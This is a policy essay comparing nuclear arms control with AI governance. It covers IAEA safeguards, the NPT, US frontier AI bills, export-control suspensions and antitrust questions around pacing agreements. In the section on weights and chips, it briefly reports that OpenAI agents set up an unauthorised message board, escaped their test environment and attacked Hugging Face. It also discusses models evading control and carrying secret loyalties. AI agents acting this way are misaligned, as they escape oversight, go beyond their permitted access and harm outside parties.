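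Historians of technology policy still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two accounts. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn that rivals will see the same motive in AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Forethought's proposed AI project is open to that objection, since the United States would start with 52% of the votes and other members would promise not to build a competitor.

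### Five nuclear states and everyone else

Once the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb too, secrecy made less sense. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a bargain called "Atoms for Peace", under which countries could get nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and to check that they stayed peaceful. The AEC also had both jobs, and combining them later discredited it. In 1974 India exploded a device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

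The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear material. In return, it gets help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

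The treaty's promises are much easier to enforce against states without nuclear weapons than against those with them. Inspectors check Japan's compliance against a measured quantity of material, and a monitoring body can report a breach to the UN Security Council. The American duty to disarm has no deadline, numerical target or inspectors. The Security Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five recognised nuclear states. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect, peaking at about 70,000, and is still around 12,000.

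So the NPT limited how many governments had the bomb but did little to limit those that already had it. Non-nuclear countries did gain some security, which helps explain why almost all of them joined. A country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same, and each is more willing to do so if inspectors are checking the others. But joining also meant accepting a lower status than the nuclear powers, and West Germany and Japan waited until the mid-1970s to ratify.

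Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They see no similar basis for an AI treaty yet. In their view, the leading powers would first need a shared idea of what a stable balance in AI looks like.

### Counting to eight kilograms

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that the IAEA uses to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They start from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

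A plant keeps accounts of its plutonium much as a bank does of its cash, and inspectors check them with their own measurements:

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg, ships 220 kg and has 77 kg at the end. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in pipes, or they may never have existed, because every measurement contains some error.

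If the errors in the balance had a standard deviation of 2 kg, inspectors could investigate whenever more than 3.3 kg seemed to be missing. An honest plant would face a false alarm about one year in twenty. If somebody took 8 kg, there would be about a 99% chance of a measured shortfall above 3.3 kg.

A much larger plant might have errors of 10 kg. To keep false alarms at one in twenty, inspectors would have to raise the alarm level to about 16.5 kg. They would then have only about a 20% chance of noticing that 8 kg was missing. The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on the annual balance at large plants. It also uses seals and cameras, and measures stocks more often because it aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month.

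Because of the number, a government knows in advance what the agency's inspectors are looking for. The inspectors can apply the same figure to a friendly country and to one under suspicion, without deciding whether either plans to build a bomb. A country with nothing to hide can prove something about its stock by letting them weigh it.

The accounts cover only what a government declares or inspectors discover. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly on a site where the IAEA was already checking declared material. Many countries have since accepted a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. The eight kilograms don't trigger punishment by themselves. The agency's board of 35 governments decides whether to send a case to the Security Council, whose response depends on politics.

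### Rules or pressure?

The American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the nuclear analogy in September 2026. Minval Politika published it in Russian under the title *Foreign Affairs*, and Digi24 summarized it in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. The critique accepts that the results of nuclear controls look impressive. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do.

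But it credits much of this to pressure from powerful states. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States offered protection and access to its markets, and threatened to cut off military support. Libya gave in after years of American and British pressure. Others stopped for their own reasons. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway.

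Some of the cases are weaker than others. According to the critique, Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme, but the 1981 strike destroyed a reactor, and the secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later came after that strike. American pressure doesn't show that the treaty was useless either, because it is easier to demand that a country stop when it has signed a promise and an inspector has found a discrepancy. The pressure and the rules operated together, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

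Small countries gained little control over large ones, whether treaty rules or American pressure did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If the rules worked, they preserved an advantage for five states. If pressure mattered more, the United States was the enforcer, and it could press hard on Taiwan while tolerating the bomb in Israel.

The absence of nuclear war is even weaker evidence that nuclear controls worked. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The control system depended on luck then, so it would be risky to copy it for AI.

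### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorts them into four groups by the problem they address.

The first group looks at the earliest years. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret. Grace finds that he had limited or ambiguous success. Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord concludes that AI developers can't put off safety research until just before they build something dangerous and hope secrecy will give them time, because rivals would be too close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add a more hopeful lesson, that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

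A second group of papers is about rivalry between states. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. In their version, a country might not try to dominate the world with superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. Stafford and colleagues use a model of technology races to show that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner.

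The third group proposes international bodies and treaties. The fourth, which Hatz calls quite optimistic, covers safety rules within a country. One of its proposals is that AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. This has the same weakness as the accident limits already discussed, because nobody knows how to calculate the risk of a coup.

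Hatz mainly concludes that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps people describe strategic problems, learn from plans that failed and discuss bold proposals. That is a fair defence against critics who only list differences. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a criticism that is harder to answer in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract governments from practical rules for each sector. A bold proposal does harm if officials spend years on it instead of writing a narrower rule that would have worked.

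The distribution of power isn't one of Hatz's four groups and comes up mainly as an objection. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear system did.

### Nuclear-style proposals for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the right to inspect AI systems above some threshold of ability or compute. Many researchers have since developed the idea, but most of those in Hatz's review warn against copying the agency directly, because it has struggled to enforce its own rules and because software is much harder to monitor than uranium.

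Other proposals copy the NPT's bargain. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let only countries with adequate domestic regulation have powerful chips. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's plan, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and restricting the supply of chips to countries outside the agreement.

The effect of these plans depends on who decides whether a country's regulation is adequate. If the chip-producing countries decide, they gain a new way to extract concessions from everyone else. Exclusion would also do more harm than it did under the NPT, because a country can have good hospitals and competitive industries without the bomb but might fall behind in both without powerful chips. The promise to share benefits therefore needs at least as much detail as the promise to regulate, such as a guaranteed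 amount of computing for each member and an outside body that checks whether members receive it. Without that detail, the promise could go unfulfilled, like the NPT's promise to disarm.

In November 2026 twelve experts, including Chinese and Western researchers, examined how the United States and China might check each other's promises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification would make both countries more confident that the other was keeping a shared safety commitment, and so let them cooperate on more cross-border risks. This is more modest than an AI version of the NPT, and it addresses the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, which was that neither side would move first on trust. But the NPT also began as a joint interest of two superpowers, and a US-China agreement would do little for anyone else.

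Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The most concrete American proposal of that month is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document with three parts:

- **A hazard scale.** Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The models for this are the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control.
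- **Examiners inside the companies.** Federal staff would work permanently at the most advanced developers, with full access to their facilities and models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.
- **Liability for defence AI.** Military suppliers would have to test their systems independently and disclose known risks. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could be liable for the harm, where rules written for traditional weapons might protect it today.

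This goes some way towards an enforceable demand. It names the bodies that must act, sets one deadline and lets an official who doesn't work for the company see the evidence. It is much less specific about what an examiner could do after finding a dangerous model that wasn't for military use.

The framework's larger gap is that it treats AI as a hazard and not as a source of power. Its scale of three risks leaves out the possibility that a chief executive has a private copy of the best model, or that a model is loyal to one person. The framework also keeps examiners out of business decisions, which protects companies from political interference but might stop an examiner from asking who has access to an unreleased model, unless the rules defined that as a security matter. Adding secret loyalties and unauthorised access to the hazard scale would close much of the gap without creating another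 agency.

The examiners would need limits too, because a president could misuse control over them as easily as control over an approval agency. Fixed terms would help, as would requiring examiners to send the same findings to Congress and the White House.

### Weights, chips and private companies

Nuclear accounting works because stealing plutonium reduces the plant's stock. If 8 kg goes to a secret laboratory, the equation above can reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted the files before and after the theft would find nothing missing. The fingerprints that Forethought recommends would show whether somebody had altered the weights, but not how many copies exist.

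Open-weight models are even harder to control. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a developer can hardly contain a model after releasing it openly. A company also has commercial reasons to distribute its models as widely as possible, while armies keep nuclear weapons under guard. Unlike plutonium, AI agents can also plan their own escape. War on the Rocks reports that OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

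Chips look like a better counterpart to plutonium, because they are physical and few companies can make them. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks governments could make AI treaties about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and started developing verification methods now. The comparison still holds only partly, for several reasons.

Chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than a stock of plutonium. Small counting errors also matter. At the end of 2025 the five leading developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the world's total. Missing 1% of the world's total would overlook more than 120,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Inspectors could track chips more easily than the material in a large plutonium plant, because chips are separate objects that can carry serial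 numbers. But they would need records of those numbers from the factory onwards, and many chips are already in use or have been smuggled.

A significant quantity of chips is hard to define because fewer chips can do the same work given more time. Ten thousand chips can do in ten months what a hundred thousand do in one, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall if the builder takes longer. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halved every year, a limit set at 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,000 after five years to catch the same ability. A user can also rent chips in another country over the internet. Chip controls don't stop people from running a model that someone has already trained and copied, because running it takes far less hardware than training it did.

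Ownership is the other big difference. Companies such as General Electric ran some of the AEC's plants, but the government owned the plants and everything they produced. AI developers own their models, raise their own money and sell to the government as one customer among many. An international agency deals with governments, and a government can't promise much about AI unless its own law lets it inspect its companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

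The nuclear comparison would fit AI better if a government took over the leading developers. That government would hold a monopoly like the Atomic Energy Commission's, but over a technology with far more uses than the bomb, including many that would help a leader watch, persuade or replace people at home. A civilian monopoly can end up as one person's authority, as it did in the United States, where the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

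### Were the limits given by physics?

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls today's small number of nuclear states "hardly inevitable". Knowledge of how to build the bomb spread quickly, and even fairly poor countries could build one if they were willing to make the sacrifices. About two dozen countries still have some of that capacity as a hedge. Critics of the analogy between nuclear and AI regulation tend to describe nuclear control as easier than it looked at the time.

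Even the numbers in nuclear controls were partly matters of choice. Experts recommended 8 kg of plutonium to the IAEA as a workable threshold that allows for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, so the threshold doesn't separate safe amounts from dangerous ones, and some critics have long thought it too high. Diplomats chose 1 January 1967 as the cutoff for nuclear states because it fitted the five countries that had already tested a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, a figure that came out of bargaining over how quickly Iran could make a bomb.

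AI negotiators could therefore agree on imperfect limits and revise them, without finding the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. But nuclear negotiators were arguing over limits on material they could weigh, and no country could physically make a bomb from a few grams of it. AI negotiators would also have to agree on what to measure, and agree again as each measure went out of date.

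One episode suggests how they might begin. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the main difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests was how many inspections each could make per year on the other's territory. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The two countries never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance.

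The 1963 test ban treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but it left the two superpowers free to test underground, where they went on improving their weapons for almost thirty years. France and China refused to sign, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere later in the 1960s. The AI equivalent would be to start with the largest data centres, which outsiders can find by their size and electricity use, and leave smaller ones for later.

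## Do safety rules and competition rules for AI work against each other?

A safety rule for AI can concentrate power even while it makes the technology safer. Companies that can't afford the required tests may leave the market, and an official who can stop a model gains power over the companies that remain. Competition rules can also do harm if they keep developers racing when all of them would rather slow down.

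### Who can afford the tests?

Testing favours large companies when it costs every company about the same, as drug trials did. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that AI regulation would put young companies out of business because only rich, established developers could comply. How far this is true depends on the threshold at which the rules start to apply.

The most detailed American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), ties a developer's duties to its size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each such model it releases and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, which over three years has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, must also write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large"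 developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, must also have a government-licensed evaluator judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

Suppose such an evaluation costs $20 million a year. That would be about 0.6% of annual AI spending for a developer that barely qualifies as very large, and 6% for one that barely qualifies for the lower tier. The bill exempts the smaller developer from the evaluation.

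These exemptions carry a risk, since a small developer can also build a dangerous model. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though Anthropic's chief science officer has disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Size tiers also don't stop the largest developers from shaping the rules. Under the House bill, each risk plan must explain how the developer follows widely accepted industry practices, and those will probably be the practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral similarly argues that a company that helps set the threshold for a shared safety test can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

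That is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency can drift into capture without any bribery, by relying on the industry for its experts, evidence and sense of what is reasonable.

Companies can also influence their evaluators by paying them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation with independent standards. The House bill requires evaluators to prove their independence from the AI industry, and an evaluator can lose its licence if the models it passed turn out to be poorly protected. But each developer would still hire its own evaluator, so it could look for a lenient one. The Commerce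 Department could prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself and charging developers for the evaluations.

Independence is hard to establish even for a non-profit. METR, which investigated a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative points out that Holden Karnofsky co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A competitor of Anthropic might therefore object to METR having a say in the release of the competitor's models, even though these ties don't show that METR has gone easy on anyone.

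Government testers would not be paid by the developers they test, and using them could spare small developers the cost of testing. But Lorica doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand the systems. Government testers would also work for politicians, who may want power over AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A suspension under export controls

The American government can already block access to an AI model through export controls, which restrict the technology that can leave the country. On 12 June 2026, these controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes as the company's most advanced. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

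Officials may have had good reasons for the June suspension. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that AI models were "now tools of global and national strategic consequence". But the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. That history doesn't prove the suspension was a reprisal, but outsiders needed to see the government's reasons and evidence before they could rule one out. Export controls are badly suited to such scrutiny, because Congress exempted most decisions under them from the law that ordinarily lets courts review agency actions.

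President Trump has opposed new rules for AI companies, while his administration has used existing ones against Anthropic. On 14 September he dismissed calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The White House has also opposed state rules, writing to the Utah Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI safety bill. The bill then failed to pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

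Trump prefers voluntary promises. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves open later regulation, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for binding government standards.

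Without a new law, AI companies have few duties, but officials still have broad powers that Congress granted for other purposes. A good AI law could restrain both the companies and the officials.

### Who could halt a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve the model either helping someone make a weapon, such as a biological one; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release.

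The bill's text sets out the steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary judgement and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show that the evidence supports the order, but may also choose who conducts the hearing.
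3. The secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs a written finding of fact. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but it stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June. A provisional order could last that long and end before a judge was allowed to review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. Anthropic won its case in California by arguing that officials were punishing it for criticising them, and the exception might not cover that argument. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the order stayed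 in force.

The bill would also bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around the ban by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology away from China. The president can also dismiss a commerce secretary who refuses to act, so the rule would do more to make a president explain an order than to prevent one.

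Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to lawmakers, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the same Washington court to halt a model. The threshold is again $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would bar any other agency or official from halting a model's development, release or internal use. As reported, that ban has no exception for halts ordered for other reasons, so it might have prevented the June suspension.

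Requiring a judge's approval is the stronger protection against a vindictive official. It can be quick, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. It would be harder to persuade a judge who knows little about AI that a danger is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Anthropic would also be subject to the law.

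In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third version. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), it would require developers to take reasonable care and let the commerce secretary ask them to prove that they had. The government could also send in its own auditors. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, but had not agreed on who would make the final decision.

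On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published another proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or released a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous ones. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, goes further and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Anyone who broke the act's ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

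| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, with court review of final orders | Referred to House committees in July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Undecided, with a possible role for federal courts | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Pitched to lawmakers by October |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Institute's summary names no official or court | Published on 4 December |
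| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Unveiled in September |

None of these proposals treats concentrated power as a danger in its own right. Sanders and Casar come closest, because their ban covers AI that could overthrow or undermine the US government. But the ban depends on what an AI system can do, so it might not cover a weaker system that obeyed someone plotting a coup. A president who wanted control of the industry would also be tempted to take over their single agency.

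The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not cover market power or secret loyalties, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. The bill does require developers to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights. They would have to report a change by an employee who secretly made a model loyal to someone, but might not have to report the same change if the chief executive had authorised it.

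The bills would also affect the states, which the president doesn't control. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose risks, accept audits or report incidents. Such duties make up most of California's SB 53. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law. Trahan issued a newer summary on 19 November, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast.

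Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the House bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but it will expire in January along with every other bill this Congress hasn't passed. Cruz has expressed frustration at the lack of a bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, but they would need two-thirds of each to override a veto.

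### Unwinding the cloud companies' stakes

The safety bills would not change who owns the leading developers. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or part of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

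FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and harder for others to get computing power and skilled engineers. An investor might also see technical and financial secrets that its competitors could not. The report didn't find that anyone had broken the law.

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to aicentral. Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic.

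The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes letting governments ban some of these ties outright. For example, they might bar a chip designer from investing in AI developers and a model developer from entering related markets. This is the structural separation that broke up AT&T. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* explains the danger of such ties with two ideas from competition law. In input foreclosure, a company denies its competitors something they need, such as chips. In customer foreclosure, it blocks their access to buyers, perhaps through a phone's operating system.

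American officials have tried to force such a sale. After a court found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI developers. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for notice of future investments.

The objection is reasonable, even though Anthropic had an interest in keeping its investor, because few other investors can supply money and computing power on that scale. A lighter demand would let the cloud companies keep their shares but cancel the rights that give them influence, such as commitments to use one cloud and access to a developer's plans. Microsoft, for example, could then profit from OpenAI's success without knowing its competitor's plans.

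Merger law is a weak tool because it covers only deals that give an investor enough influence over a company. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, fell outside its powers. The AI Now Institute complains in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage* that the authority "simply threw in the towel". The institute adds that even deals covered by merger law are hard to block, because officials must usually show harm in a clearly defined market.

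The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* argues that there is much less need to intervene. It points out that OpenAI, a newcomer, leads in consumer AI and that Anthropic seems to be ahead among businesses. That is good evidence against a monopoly in models, but weaker evidence that the cloud companies lack power, since both developers depend on them for computing capacity.

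### Opening phones and apps to competing agents

A personal agent can't do much without access to other companies' products. It has to read a calendar, send messages through an app and respond when its owner speaks to the phone. A company that owns the phone's software can give its own agent these abilities and withhold them from competing agents.

An interoperability rule would require equal access and let users take an agent's memory of their tastes and habits to a competitor. Utah has passed a similar law that requires social networks, from July 2027, to let users move their data, including contact lists, to a competing service through an open protocol, according to Broadband Breakfast.

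Limits on bundling would stop a company from using one popular product to impose another. In September 2025 the judge in the search case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, search engine or browser. A phone maker can therefore offer Gemini and a competing assistant side by side. But Google may still pay to have its products installed, and the order applies only to Google.

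European regulators have gone further. In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. In December it began investigating whether Meta was illegally shutting competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp, which includes Meta's own assistant. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new WhatsApp terms during the authority's own investigation. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has.

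In late 2024, the US FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses. The News International reported that Britain's regulator was targeting Microsoft's business software over competition concerns by October 2026.

Safety and competition conflict directly over access to phones and apps. An agent that can open someone's email and bank account could do serious damage if criminals hijacked it, so Google or Meta may have good reason to refuse a badly secured one. Each could also use security as an excuse to keep out a good competitor. AT&T made the same argument about other companies' telephones, and it became much weaker once the FCC wrote technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. An independent security test could likewise weaken the argument for refusing agents, if every company that passed it had a right to access.

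### Merger control after a fall in the market

AI shares fell worldwide on 14 September after leading developers called for a slower pace, according to Reuters. A longer fall could make the industry more concentrated, because developers that lost money would struggle to find new investors, and the companies with the most cash to buy them would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

American merger law has a "failing firm" defence for such sales. The companies must show that the weaker one is likely to collapse, that reorganisation would probably not save it and that nobody else is available to buy it. The last condition will matter most in AI. A cloud company that is a developer's investor, supplier and creditor can help decide whether the developer fails, and may know better than any outsider what it is worth.

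Competition agencies could require a public search for other buyers before accepting the defence. They could also consider selling the developer's chips, models and contracts separately, so that smaller companies could afford some of them. Skrmetti and Frazier warn that regulators have been too passive about AI acquisitions and could let a few giants buy young competitors, as happened in social media. But if all such purchases were banned, fewer investors would finance start-ups, because they often expect to get their money back by selling to a larger company.

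### Permission to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing AI developers discuss joint limits on the pace of their work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Any developer is free to slow down on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. But a cautious company may lose the lead to a reckless one. The legal site Lawfare cites research by Amanda Askell and others that describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

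A toy example shows the problem. Two developers must each decide whether to pause for safety work or keep racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for developer A, and B's position is the same:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off racing. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3.

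American antitrust law makes it risky for companies even to discuss slowing AI development together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could look like a plan to restrict output or slow innovation. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe triple damages. American engineers who had agreed not to compete on price argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

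The competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 began asking the public whether to replace them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Lawfare suggests a limited legal protection for safety work, perhaps modelled on an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

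That would be much narrower than what the companies want. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). By "moat-digging", the administration meant building a barrier against competitors. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

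Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". The suspicion is understandable, because if every leading developer delayed its next model, each could sell its current one for longer and spend less on replacing it. The agreement would also help whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A sincere safety agreement could affect customers in the same way as a cartel, so Amodei's motives aren't enough to judge the agreement by.

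An exemption might not even produce the slowdown. It would let the two developers in the example talk, but it wouldn't change the numbers in the table, and each could still gain by promising to pause and then racing in secret. If an inspector caught anyone who raced and imposed a penalty worth more than 1, pausing would be the better choice whatever the other developer did, and the two would never need to meet. Amodei accepts much of this. His essay, quoted in The American Conservative, describes regulation of all American frontier developers as the most effective way to set the pace.

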